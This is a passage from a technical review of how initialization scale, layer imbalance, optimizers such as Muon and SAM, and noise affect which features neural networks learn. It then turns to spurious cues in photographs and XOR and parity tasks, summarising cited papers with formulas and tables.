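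The race equations do not predict the constant 40% threshold observed in these experiments. With 10, 40 and 100 domains, 40% means 4, 16 and 40 outputs per input, which by the calculation above would give the shared path a lead of about 10-fold, 70-fold and 270-fold. If a tenfold lead were enough, one or two outputs per input would suffice with 100 domains. Part of the discrepancy may come from the images, since a different transformation in each domain makes a common code harder to find.

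Which routes the training set contains may matter as much as how many. In *Attention to task structure for cognitive flexibility*, Zhang, Senoussi and Verguts (2026) built a similar grid in which each task combines a property to attend to, such as color, with a finger to respond with. In a two-by-two grid, they trained two tasks that shared neither a property nor a finger, and accuracy on the other two was only about 25%. In a three-by-three grid, training six of the nine tasks raised accuracy on the remaining three to 49% for an ordinary network and to between 66% and 95% for networks that learned where to direct attention. Transfer also improved when the trained tasks formed a connected graph, linked by shared properties or fingers. The experiments compare architectures and sets of tasks, so they do not show how initialization scale interacts with connectedness.

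The image experiments also repeated the scale sweep, multiplying the initial weights by factors from 10 down to 0.0001. The networks performed well on trained routes at every scale, but transfer appeared only at the smaller scales. The MNIST sweep used ten outputs per input, which is 10% of the routes with 100 domains and 25% with 40 domains. Some transfer therefore appears below 40% of the routes, the share at which transfer matches training performance.

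### Networks that learn their own gates

The theory's two main restrictions are that the experimenter sets the gates for every example and that the network is linear between them. Saxe and colleagues kept the experimenter-set gates but relaxed the linearity restriction in additional MNIST experiments with leaky ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.01. Untrained routes caught up with trained ones at about 25% coverage, so the nonlinearity lowered the coverage needed in that test.

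An ordinary ReLU unit is its own gate, since it is on for some inputs and off for others. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) looked for gated linear networks that reproduce how ReLU networks train. In one small classification problem, both a linear rule and a more complicated nonlinear rule fit the data. The researchers calculated how fast a gated network would learn each rule, and a ReLU network with 128 hidden units and small initial weights closely matched the calculation for the faster one. It switched to the nonlinear rule while a linear one would still have been sufficient.

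In the main task, a network must produce an object's properties in one of three contexts. Some properties are the same in every context, and others apply in only one. The ReLU network's training matched that of a gated network with one path active in all three contexts and three other paths, each active in two. The ReLU network did not develop a separate group of units for each context, and a gated network with one path per context learned more slowly. With four or five contexts, each of these other paths was active in all contexts but one, so reuse increased with the number of contexts.

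This is good evidence that a network that learns its own gates can come to reuse paths across contexts instead of learning separate ones, but the sharing is only partial. A path active in two contexts produces some wrong properties, which other paths must cancel. The experiment also does not test transfer, because every object appears in every context during training. Jarvis and colleagues add that the method is informative only if a few paths can describe the network. With two hidden layers, the timing of learning already varied between runs.

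Learned gates can also lead to separation. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (*Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, 2024) trained two weight matrices and their gates together on two tasks that alternated in blocks. The tasks required perpendicular outputs for the same input, so one matrix could not solve both. When the gates learned faster than the weights and a penalty kept the gates positive and bounded, each matrix specialized in one task. Without the faster gates and the penalty, both matrices relearned the current task in every block. The initial weights were small in both versions, so small weights alone did not produce specialization, and the order of the examples and the constraints on the gates also mattered.

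### Whether the winning solution lasts

In the routing task, the shared path removes the residual and training stops, so the network keeps the common code. In other models, training can continue. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure sharing on a continuous scale. For a network that sees red and blue objects, they compare the direction that separates squares from circles among the red objects with the corresponding direction among the blue ones. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 when the network represents shape along the same direction for both colors.

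In their two-layer linear model, if shape is the dominant signal and the initial score is below its final value, the highest score during training rises toward 1 as σ shrinks. The final score does not depend on σ. It is

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}},$$

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ compare the strength of the shape-color interaction with that of shape itself, in the inputs and in the targets. With values of 0.5 and 0.1, every network ends at 0.63, but one with very small initial weights first spends a long time near 1. That period grows in proportion to ln(1/σ), so a network that stops after a fixed training time can appear to have a permanently shared code. The final value describes unlimited training, in which the hidden weights keep growing and the influence of their starting size fades. Yang and colleagues also trained small ResNets on rendered shapes from 20 seeds and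 found that the highest score fell as the initialization scale increased.

A large step size can also stop one path from dominating. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) studies parallel paths that receive the same input and contribute to the same output. With small steps, the path that starts slightly larger takes over, as in the two-feature model with equal strengths and three or more layers. But gradient descent can settle at a solution only if the step size times the largest curvature of the loss is below 2. For two paths of 20 layers and a target of size 1, this curvature is 20 when one path produces the whole output, so steps larger than 0.1 make that solution unstable. Dividing the output equally between the paths lowers the curvature by 46%.

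With steps above that limit, one path still dominated early in training. The error then began to oscillate, which moved part of the output back to the other path. Kim and Lee saw the same change in a three-layer network with smooth tanh units. Their paths are copies that serve a single task, so the result does not show whether large steps would also break up a code that serves many routes. It does limit the race equations, which assume infinitely small steps. With large steps, a path can win the race and still not hold all of the output at the end of training.

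## Unbalanced layers and other optimizers

Two networks with the same initialization scale σ can still differ in the relative scales of their layers' initial weights, or in how the optimizer turns a gradient into a step. Either difference can change which features grow and whether they compete.

### The balance between two layers

Each hidden neuron in a two-layer network has a vector of input weights $w$ and an output weight $a$. It contributes $a\,(w\cdot x)$ to the output of a linear network and $a\max(0,\,w\cdot x)$ to the output of a ReLU network. Multiplying $a$ by ten and dividing $w$ by ten leaves this contribution unchanged but changes how the neuron learns, because the gradient on $w$ is proportional to $a$, and the gradient on $a$ is proportional to the length of $w$.

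Kunin and colleagues describe the split by the imbalance

$$D = a^2 - \|w\|^2.$$

With infinitely small steps, $a^2$ and $\|w\|^2$ always change at the same rate, so $D$ keeps its starting value throughout training. The contribution has a size, $c = a\|w\|$, and a direction, which is the direction of $w$. For a given pull from the residual, the two change at speeds proportional to

$$\text{size:}\ \ a^2+\|w\|^2=\sqrt{D^2+4c^2}, \qquad\quad \text{direction:}\ \ \frac{a}{\|w\|}=\frac{\sqrt{D^2+4c^2}+D}{2c}.$$

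The table applies these formulas to three neurons whose contributions all have size 0.0001.

| $a$ | Length of $w$ | $D$ | Speed of size change | Speed of turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | +0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The top and bottom neurons have the same two weight sizes, swapped between the layers, but the top one turns 10,000 times as fast. Kunin and colleagues call a neuron with positive $D$ upstream, because its earlier layer learns faster, and one with negative $D$ downstream. Giving the layers different learning rates has a similar effect.

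### Linear and ReLU networks respond differently

In a linear network, strong imbalance in either direction makes training lazier. The tangent kernel of a single linear neuron is $a^2(x\cdot x') + (w\cdot x)(w\cdot x')$. In a strongly upstream neuron, the first term dominates and $a$ hardly changes, so the kernel stays nearly constant even though $w$ turns quickly. In a strongly downstream neuron, the second term dominates and $w$ barely turns at first, so the neuron fits the labels as well as it can along its starting direction. If error remains, $w$ then turns slowly, and rich training begins after a delay that grows with the size of $D$.

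In the cow photographs, a single downstream neuron can fit every label without changing direction, so its random initial direction determines how much of the output comes from the shape and how much from the background. If that direction happens to weight the shape twice as heavily as the background, the shape supplies 62% of the output despite being the weaker feature. With many such neurons, the random directions average out, and the background supplies 61%, its usual share in the lazy regime.

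Imbalance also limits the effect of a small initialization in the two-feature model. Suppose each feature has one input weight and one output weight, and the product of the two weights starts at 0.0001. The background ends up supplying 88% of the output if both weights start at 0.01, 80% if they start at 0.1 and 0.001, and 62% if they start at 1 and 0.0001. The share falls because a feature's contribution grows at a nearly constant rate until it reaches about half the size of $D$, and only then grows exponentially.

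The larger of the two weights therefore acts as the effective σ. If it is 0.1 for the stronger feature and 0.2 for the weaker one, the stronger feature needs an advantage of about 0.22 to win, however small the other weights are. Kunin and colleagues find a matching result for wide linear networks. Under a symmetry condition on the starting weights, the bias towards few modes follows the penalty that Woodworth and colleagues derived, with the size of $D$ replacing σ².

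In a ReLU network, the direction of $w$ also determines which inputs activate the neuron. As an upstream neuron turns, it becomes active on different examples, which changes the kernel even though the weights hardly move. Upstream imbalance therefore makes training rich, and features form faster than from a balanced start. Downstream neurons keep their directions and change only in size, so training stays lazy unless the network has too few neurons to fit the data that way.

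Kunin and colleagues tested this with the imitation experiment of Chizat and colleagues. When the overall scale at initialization was small, upstream networks aligned closely with the directions of the smaller network they imitated, but downstream networks did not align at all. A small σ therefore does not guarantee feature learning in a ReLU network, and winner-take-all selection requires feature learning.

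Other experiments suggest that the balance between layers matters in deeper networks too. Kunin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, a task on which networks often memorize the training examples long before they generalize. Shrinking only the initial embedding weights, less than 6% of all parameters, shortened that delay considerably. In image networks, the learning speed of the first layer affected how closely its filters resembled edge detectors. These experiments measure how quickly and how clearly features form, so they don't show which of two features a network would learn if either were enough for the task.

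### Identical neurons, different roles

Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, isolates the effect of imbalance by starting all neurons with the same function. The "gauge" of the title is the freedom to rescale a neuron's two sets of weights without changing its contribution.

The target is a single ReLU neuron with Gaussian inputs. Two networks are trained on it, each with eight neurons that all start at 45 degrees to the target direction, with a contribution of size 1/8 each. In the control network, every neuron has $D = 32$. The neurons stay identical as they turn towards the target, and each ends up supplying an eighth of the output. In the other network, one neuron has $D = 32$ and seven have $D = -32$. The first ends up supplying the entire output, and the contributions of the other seven go to zero. The two networks compute the same function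 as each other both before and after training.

With these values, the larger of a neuron's two weights is about 5.7 and the smaller about 0.02. All eight contributions can change in size equally fast at the start, but given the same training signal, the upstream neuron turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others. It reaches the target direction while they still point about 45 degrees away from it. Any output they produce is then an error, so training shrinks their contributions. The signal that could have turned them also disappears as the residual does.

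Wang proves this outcome for starting angles of up to 60 degrees and a sufficiently large imbalance. The difficult part is showing that the slow neurons never catch up. After the upstream neuron has learned the feature, each other neuron rotates by a total of at most order $1/D^2$. In the simulation with eight neurons and $D = \pm 32$, this rotation was about a millionth of a radian. The upstream neuron also learned the feature in every run on finite training sets of 512 to 8,192 examples, with 20 seeds per setting.

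In a further experiment, the target had two features, with sizes 1 and 0.8 and directions 80 degrees apart. The eight neurons now started in different directions, and Wang made two of them upstream and the other six downstream. A run counted as a success if the two upstream neurons each matched one feature closely and the other six contributed almost nothing.

| Upstream neurons | $D = \pm16$ | $D = \pm32$ | $D = \pm64$ |
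|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4, one nearer each feature | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 2 and 3, one nearer each feature | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 and 2, both nearer the first feature | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Making neurons 2 and 3 the upstream pair instead of neurons 1 and 4 changed which neurons learned the features, even though every neuron started with the same function as before. When both upstream neurons started nearer the first feature, they sometimes both stayed near it, and downstream neurons kept part of the second feature. So starting direction still matters, even when the imbalance is large.

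This experiment concerns which neuron learns a feature. It does not show which of two redundant features the network would use, because each feature accounted for its own part of the target and the network had to learn both, as in the tensor problem of Ben Arous and colleagues.

Wang's starting weights are also far from small. If both sets of weights in a neuron are smaller than 0.1, $D$ lies between −0.01 and 0.01, whereas the smallest imbalance Wang tested was 2. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights during training, would also weaken the effect because it shrinks $D$ exponentially.

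### Muon: equal steps for strong and weak features

Some optimizers remove the feedback that makes features compete. One is Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. The gradient of a weight matrix has its own modes, each with a singular value that measures how large the gradient is along that mode. Muon replaces all the nonzero singular values with approximately 1, so the matrix moves about equally far along strong and weak modes.

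Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, work out the consequences for a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and aligned weights. They leave out Muon's momentum, which averages gradients over several steps. If every step uses all the training examples, the learned amount $u$ of a mode with strength $s$ follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{u}\;\operatorname{sign}(s-u).$$

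The weights, which have size $\sqrt u$, therefore grow at a constant speed, regardless of the mode's strength or current size. This removes the feedback between layers that delays the learning of weak modes under gradient descent.

In the day-and-night example, with mode strengths of 1 and 0.5 and a tiny σ, both modes follow the same curve until time 1.4. The weaker mode finishes then because its final value is smaller, and the stronger one finishes at time 2. Reducing σ further hardly changes these times, so it cannot create a plateau between them.

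We can apply the same rule to redundant features in a diagonal network, where Muon reduces to taking the sign of each gradient. The weights of the background and the shape then grow equally fast until their contributions together fit the label, with shares in the ratio $s_1$ to $s_2$, or 56% to 44%. A head start for either feature stops mattering as σ shrinks, so small initialization makes this split repeatable, but the network still relies on both features.

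Jacobs and Burkholz show that small batches change this. Suppose the gradient along one mode is 0.1 and the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 1. The sign is then positive in 54% of steps, and the average update is 0.08. With a gradient of 0.05, the average update is 0.04. When the noise is large compared with the gradient, the average update is again proportional to the gradient, so stronger modes grow faster.

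For noise whose variance is proportional to the loss, they derive

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{u}\,(s-u)$$

after a change in the unit of time. The modes with strengths 1 and 0.5 now reach half their final size at times 1.8 and 2.5. The stronger one leads, but the gap does not widen as σ shrinks, as it does under gradient descent. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge that this predicted separation is weaker than the clear sequence they saw in simulations with small batches. They suspect that their noise model is too simple, because it treats all directions alike.

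They also show that, from tiny starting weights, the noisy version of a diagonal network with $L$ layers ends at the solution whose coefficients, each raised to the power $1 + 1/L$, have the smallest sum. The shares of two redundant features are then in the ratio $s_1^{L+1}$ to $s_2^{L+1}$. The table gives the background's share in the cow photographs for tiny, equal starting weights.

| Training method | Two layers | Twenty layers |
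|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| Sign updates, all examples in each step | 56% | 56% |
| Sign updates, strong small-batch noise | 66% | 99% |

With two layers, noise restores the order of learning but only a little of the selection. The background takes nearly everything only when there are many layers. The paper's own test of selection used a twenty-layer network and a target with five nonzero coefficients. Updates computed from all the examples fitted the training data with a dense, inaccurate solution, while small batches or added noise recovered the five coefficients.

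The evidence from larger networks is weaker. Jacobs and Burkholz trained both a small vision transformer on ImageNet and a language model with 162 million parameters at different batch sizes. They measured effective rank, which estimates how many directions a weight matrix uses. Larger batches gave higher effective ranks in both networks, but quadrupling the language model's batch size raised its total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they scaled the learning rate with the batch size. Effective rank also does not measure the order in which a network learned its features.

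### Noise under ordinary gradient descent

Small-batch noise affects Muon's average step because taking the sign is nonlinear. Gradient descent uses the gradient as it is, so the noise doesn't change its average step. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the noise still alters the order in which the network learns features over a whole run.

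They model training as a differential equation with random noise whose size depends on the current weights. If the weights are balanced and aligned with the modes, the equation splits into one for each mode. The noise along a mode is small while the mode's weights are small, because the weights multiply both the noise and the gradient. The noise peaks while the network is learning the mode and, if the labels are exact, vanishes once the network fits it. Noise therefore does little to make the network learn a weak mode before stronger ones.

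When Corlouer and colleagues simulated linear networks with four and six layers, the modes still appeared in order of decreasing strength, although noise made them take longer. The pattern also held qualitatively when the weights were neither balanced nor aligned. This supports the account of sequential learning from small weights, but each mode had its own part of the target, so redundant features did not compete. Corlouer and colleagues cite Pesme and colleagues (2021), who found that noise favored solutions with fewer features in diagonal networks, where redundant features can compete.

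Noise in the labels can have a larger effect, because it changes the balance between layers. Real gradient steps have a finite length η, so $D$ is not exactly constant. For a linear neuron and one training example with residual $r$, a step changes it by

$$\eta^2 r^2\left[(w\cdot x)^2 - a^2\|x\|^2\right].$$

If $w$ is large and $a$ is small, $D$ is negative and this change is usually positive, so the layers become more balanced. The drift normally stops when the residual reaches zero, but it continues if the experimenter keeps adding fresh noise to the labels, because the residual then never reaches zero.

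In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study SGD with label noise in a wide two-layer linear network. The input weights start much larger than the output weights, which normally makes training lazy. They prove that label noise shrinks the input weights until the network leaves the lazy regime, after which its neurons align with the target. Halving the learning rate quadruples the number of steps needed to leave the lazy regime.

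By their criterion, a network with $h$ neurons leaves the lazy regime when a neuron's weights move by more than $1/\sqrt{h}$, which is only 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. Still, the result means that the starting weights do not fix the regime for the whole of training. In a related test on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues randomly changed 5% to 20% of the labels at each step, which raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 by about 1.5 points. After they removed a large part of the weights, the network trained this way was also more accurate than one trained on unchanged labels.

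### Sharpness-aware minimization: weaker features first

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. At each step, it moves the weights a distance $R$ in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) shows that SAM can reverse the order in which a diagonal network learns its features.

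One analysis covers a classifier trained on a single example with several features of different strengths. With one layer, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) and gradient descent are biased toward the same solution. With two layers, gradient descent makes the classifier rely on the strongest feature, but SAM does not necessarily do so.

The simpler variant of SAM shifts every weight by $R$. If both weights of feature $i$ start at the same positive size, they grow at a rate proportional to

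$$s_i\,(a_i - R).$$

A feature therefore grows only if its weights start above $R$, no matter how strong the feature is. If the background's weights start at $0.9R$ and the shape's at $1.1R$, the network learns only the shape. If both start below $R$, both contributions shrink to zero, so a smaller σ can prevent any learning.

With $p \ge 3$ layers, features that start above $R$ race as they do under gradient descent, except that $a_i(0) - R$ replaces the starting weight $a_i(0)$. The stronger feature wins if

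$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} > \left(\frac{a_2(0)-R}{a_1(0)-R}\right)^{p-2}.$$

Subtracting $R$ increases the ratio between unequal starting weights. With starting weights of 0.02 and 0.03 and $R = 0.01$, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2, so in a three-layer network the feature with the smaller starting weight has to be twice as strong as the other to win. Unlike under gradient descent, this threshold depends on σ. The closer σ is to $R$, the more the random starting weights determine which feature wins.

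The other variant, which shifts all the weights together by a total distance $R$, produces what Moon and colleagues call sequential feature amplification. The network relies on weaker features at first and moves to stronger ones as training continues. They attribute this to the way SAM normalizes the gradient when it shifts the weights. With two equal weights per feature, each weight's relative growth rate is proportional to

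$$s_i\left(1-\frac{R\,s_i}{N}\right), \qquad N=\sqrt{2\sum_j s_j^2a_j^2}.$$

The subtracted part grows with the square of a feature's strength, so it slows strong features most. It matters less as the weights, and therefore $N$, grow. In the cow photographs, the shape grows faster than the background while $N$ is below $1.8R$, and the background grows faster above that. If all the weights start at σ, the switch is at a starting value of about $R$. If σ is slightly below $R$, the network amplifies the shape first, and if σ is above $R$, it favors the background from the beginning. If σ is far below $R$, both features shrink.

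Moon and colleagues prove that if the loss goes to zero, this variant eventually favors the same solution as gradient descent. For their single example, that solution uses only the strongest feature. But training ends after a finite time, and a classifier stopped early may still rely on the weaker feature. So in a two-layer network, a smaller σ can help the weaker feature under SAM, although it helps the stronger one under gradient descent.

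## Photographs and logic tasks with a misleading cue

A misleading cue is a feature that agrees with the label on most training examples but not reliably elsewhere. The core feature agrees with the label everywhere. Real training sets usually contain exceptions to the cue, such as a cow standing on sand. With such exceptions, the core feature can keep growing after the network has learned the cue, as in the earlier variant of the cow photographs with 5% exceptions. The training regime can then affect when the network learns the core feature, as well as whether it does.

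*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the start of training. If a share ε of the training examples are exceptions, the cue grows faster than the core feature when

$$(\text{size of cue})\times(1-2\varepsilon) > \text{size of core feature}.$$

This means comparing how strongly each feature predicts the label. In the cow photographs, the background feature grows faster as long as fewer than 10% of the examples are exceptions.

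### One network at three output multipliers

George and colleagues tested whether the training regime affects reliance on such cues. They trained copies of a ResNet18 image network from the same initial weights, with output multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 100. A multiplier of 1 gives ordinary training, 0.5 makes training somewhat richer, and 100 makes it lazy. They divided the learning rate by the square of the multiplier, so each step changed the output by about the same amount in every copy.

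In one experiment, the network had to predict whether the person in a photograph was blond. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. Gender is therefore a misleading cue for hair color. George and colleagues trained the network on 20,000 photographs and evaluated it on 180 from each of four groups: blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women. They used 180 per group because the test set contained only 180 blond men.

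The other experiment used Waterbirds, where the network has to tell water birds from land birds. Most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The training set has only 4,795 photographs, so George and colleagues started from a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer. They again evaluated balanced groups of 180.

Early in training, the lazy run had the highest accuracy on the balanced test photographs in both experiments. When the runs were compared at the same accuracy on photographs that fit the correlation, the lazy run was more accurate on photographs that broke it. Later the three runs converged, with the richer ones slightly ahead on Waterbirds. This is evidence that the regime affects when a network learns to handle the exceptions, but not that lazy networks end up relying on a different feature.

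Lazy training is slower than ordinary training. In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, George and colleagues trained the lazy network for 1,000 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 200. After the same number of steps, a lazy network has learned less of everything, including the cue, so it could look less biased simply because it is less trained. Comparing the networks at the same training loss, or at the same accuracy on the easy photographs, removes the effect of this difference in speed.

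There are other reasons for caution. Most women in CelebA, like most men, are not blond, so gender alone never makes "blond" the better guess. Some errors on blond men may therefore reflect how rare blond people are in the training set rather than the gender cue. On Waterbirds, the pre-trained network could already detect many features of birds and backgrounds. Both experiments changed the output multiplier, not σ, so they are relevant to initialization scale only because the multiplier and σ both control the regime.

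The same preference for the majority pattern can be useful. When George and colleagues gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs random labels, both the lazy and the ordinary network began by learning the correctly labelled ones. The lazy network started to memorize the wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled photographs had fallen to 1.5, while the ordinary network didn't start until that loss had fallen to 1.25. The ordinary network's lowest test loss was also lower. Learning the exceptions late helps here because they are mistakes, unlike the exceptions in Waterbirds, which separate the bird from the background.

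### A model with a cue and exceptions

The quadratic model of George and colleagues makes the difference in timing easy to calculate. It is a linear predictor with one coefficient β for each mode of the inputs, and each coefficient is half the square of a trained weight. Let $\beta_0$ be a coefficient's starting value, $\beta^*$ its final value, and μ the squared size of the inputs along the mode, summed over the training examples. Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

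$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = 2\mu\,\beta\,(\beta^*-\beta).$$

In the lazy regime, the factor β in front of the parentheses stays at $\beta_0$. Solving both equations for small $\beta_0$ gives the time a mode takes to reach 90% of its final value:

$$t_{\text{rich}} \approx \frac{\ln(9\beta^*/\beta_0)}{2s}, \qquad t_{\text{lazy}} \approx \frac{\ln 10}{2\mu\beta_0}, \qquad s=\mu\beta^*.$$

Here $s$ is the mode's correlation with the labels, again summed over the training examples. (The published formulas leave out constant factors, and the published ratio of two rich learning times is upside down, which would make the mode with the strongest correlation the slowest.)

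The lazy time depends on the inputs but not on the labels, so a network can learn the same examples in opposite orders in the two regimes. Suppose one training example has an input of size 2 and a label of 0.5, and another has an input of size 1, in a perpendicular direction, and a label of 4. In the lazy regime, the network learns the first example four times as fast, because μ is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. In the rich regime, it learns the second example faster, because the correlation is 1 for the first and 4 for the second.

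George and colleagues model misleading cues by giving every example a cue, a smaller core feature and its own noise. If we apply this model to the cow photographs, with 5% exceptions and negligible noise, the labels involve two modes. The larger mode combines the background and the shape. By itself, it outputs 0.99 on ordinary photographs and −0.23 on exceptions, where 1 is the correct value. The smaller mode mainly corrects the output on exceptions.

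The table compares the regimes at equal training loss, measured as the mean squared error. All coefficients start at 0.001.

| Training loss | Lazy: ordinary photographs | Lazy: exceptions | Rich: ordinary photographs | Rich: exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | −0.07 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | −0.09 | 0.82 | −0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a loss of 0.1, the rich network's output on the exceptions is about twice as far on the wrong side of zero as the lazy network's. By a loss of 0.05, the difference has almost disappeared, much as the difference between the runs on photographs shrank. The contrast is larger when measured in training time. The rich network misclassifies the exceptions for almost ten times as long as it takes to learn 90% of the larger mode, while for the lazy network the ratio is less than two.

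The model cannot show a difference in the final choice, because both regimes end at the solution that uses only the shape.

### An exclusive-or rule with a linear shortcut

In the cow photographs, a single input carries the core feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a task in which the network has to combine two inputs to find the core feature. Each example is a list of $d$ entries, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive-or. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a share ε of the examples. The remaining entries are random.

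Neither of the first two entries correlates with the label on its own, so each has a predictive strength of zero. The shortcut's strength is $1-2\varepsilon$. Four ReLU neurons are enough to represent the true rule,

$$\tfrac12\bigl(|x_1-x_2|-|x_1+x_2|\bigr),$$

but gradient descent has to turn neurons toward the directions $x_1-x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ first.

LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network together, with the logistic loss and a fresh batch of examples at every step. Each neuron's input weights start as a vector of length θ in a random direction, and its output weight starts as θ or −θ, so the layers are balanced. Here θ corresponds to σ. The theorem requires θ to be small, between a negative power of $d$ and a negative power of $\log d$.

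In the first phase, the shortcut weights come to dominate. The gradient pushes each neuron's shortcut weight toward the sign of its output weight. Since the output weight has size θ and the shortcut weight starts at about $\theta/\sqrt d$, a shortcut weight with the wrong sign changes sign almost immediately. It then grows exponentially. The neuron's weight along the exclusive-or direction can also grow exponentially, but the constant push that starts this growth is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring powers of $\log d$. The shortcut's starting weight also soon becomes negligible compared with the push from the output weight, so the random start has little influence on which feature leads.

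The second phase takes up most of training. The network now classifies ordinary examples correctly by a growing margin γ, so their residual shrinks. The shortcut weight grows at a relative rate proportional to

$$1-\varepsilon-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}},$$

while the exclusive-or weight hardly grows at all. The rate reaches zero at the margin $\gamma^*=\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, where the network's confidence matches the shortcut's reliability. With 10% exceptions, that is a confidence of 90% and a margin of 2.2. The proof needs the margin to keep growing until it is about $\ln\ln d$, which requires ε to be far below $1/\ln d$.

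Under these conditions, as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and zero on exceptions, with probability approaching 1 over the random weights and examples. The network therefore almost always follows the shortcut. However, the theorem applies only at one particular time, roughly when the network would have learned the exclusive-or rule without the shortcut, so it does not rule out the network learning the rule later.

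If the share of exceptions does not shrink as $d$ grows, the network can learn the rule later. In simulations with 100 entries and θ = 0.01, a large enough ε made the shortcut weights rise and then fall, and several neurons picked up the exclusive-or direction around step 500. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyze a simplified single neuron whose shortcut weight has already settled at the balance point. Its exclusive-or weight, which starts at $w_0$, overtakes the shortcut weight after a time of about

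$$\frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0)}{2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\gamma^*},$$

in units of steps times learning rate.

| Share of exceptions | Waiting time for $w_0=0.001$ | Added by a ten times smaller $w_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 6 |
| 1% | 84 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 571 | 167 |

How long the network relies on the shortcut depends on the logarithm of the starting weight, as in the two-feature model at $p = 2$. A smaller initialization prolongs this reliance, but the share of exceptions affects it far more.

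LaBonte and Muthukumar do not analyze large starting weights, so their theorem does not establish whether a lazy network would avoid the shortcut. Results on a related task give some reason to doubt that it would. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks judged whether two symbols were the same or different, which also depends on a relation between inputs. Rich networks reached the best possible accuracy on new symbols after training on enough different ones. Lazy networks relied on statistical associations, and the lazier they were, the more training data they needed. Lazy training may therefore reduce reliance on a cue when the network's initial features already capture the core feature well, as on Waterbirds, but not when the network has to learn that feature.

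### Simpler cues and rarer exceptions

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied both the cue's complexity and its reliability. In their main task, the core feature and the cue were both parities, which are products of several ±1 entries and are harder to learn when they include more entries. The researchers trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons on a continuing supply of new examples. They measured how long its predictions took to reach a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature on data where the cue was uninformative.

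Cues simpler than the core feature delayed learning of that feature, and even a cue almost as complex caused a substantial delay. The cue's reliability had little effect on the delay up to a threshold, above which the delay rose steeply. But the network still learned the core feature perfectly when the cue failed on only 1% of examples.

Part of the explanation is the gradient at the start of training. For a cue of $k$ entries and a core feature of $c$ entries, out of $d$ in total, the analysis by Qiu and colleagues gives a ratio of gradients of about

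$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,d^{(c-k)/2},$$

apart from constant factors. If $d = 100$ and the core feature has two more entries than the cue, the second factor is 100. The cue then has the larger gradient unless it is right barely more often than chance. For parities, a small difference in complexity can outweigh a large difference in reliability.

The rest of the explanation concerns the residual after the network has learned the cue. The network is then confident to the degree $1-\varepsilon$, which leaves a residual of ε on ordinary examples and $1-\varepsilon$ on exceptions. The average is $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, compared with ½ for a network that has learned nothing. The gradient for the core feature therefore shrinks to a fraction

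$$4\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

of its original size, an effect often called gradient starvation. The fraction is 75% with a quarter exceptions, 36% with 10% and 4% with 1%. It falls steeply only when exceptions are rare, which fits the threshold in the experiments. The same average residual appears in the waiting time of LaBonte and Muthukumar.

Qiu and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons responded to the core feature and the cue. When exceptions were rare, the cue's neurons kept their weights even after the network learned the core feature. With about 40% exceptions, the cue gradually faded. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data made the network rely less on the cue, mainly by reducing the output weights of the cue's neurons. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw a similar division in their simulations. A network that answers according to a misleading cue may therefore also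 have learned the core feature, so its errors alone do not show that nearly all the weight is on one feature.

The network does not always learn the cue clearly before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues also used staircase functions, in which learning a short product helps the network learn longer ones. On these functions, the network learned parts of the cue and the core feature at the same time. This is a problem for methods that stop training early and look for exceptions among the network's errors. On the staircase task, the examples these methods selected overlapped poorly with the true exceptions.

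### The learning rate also matters

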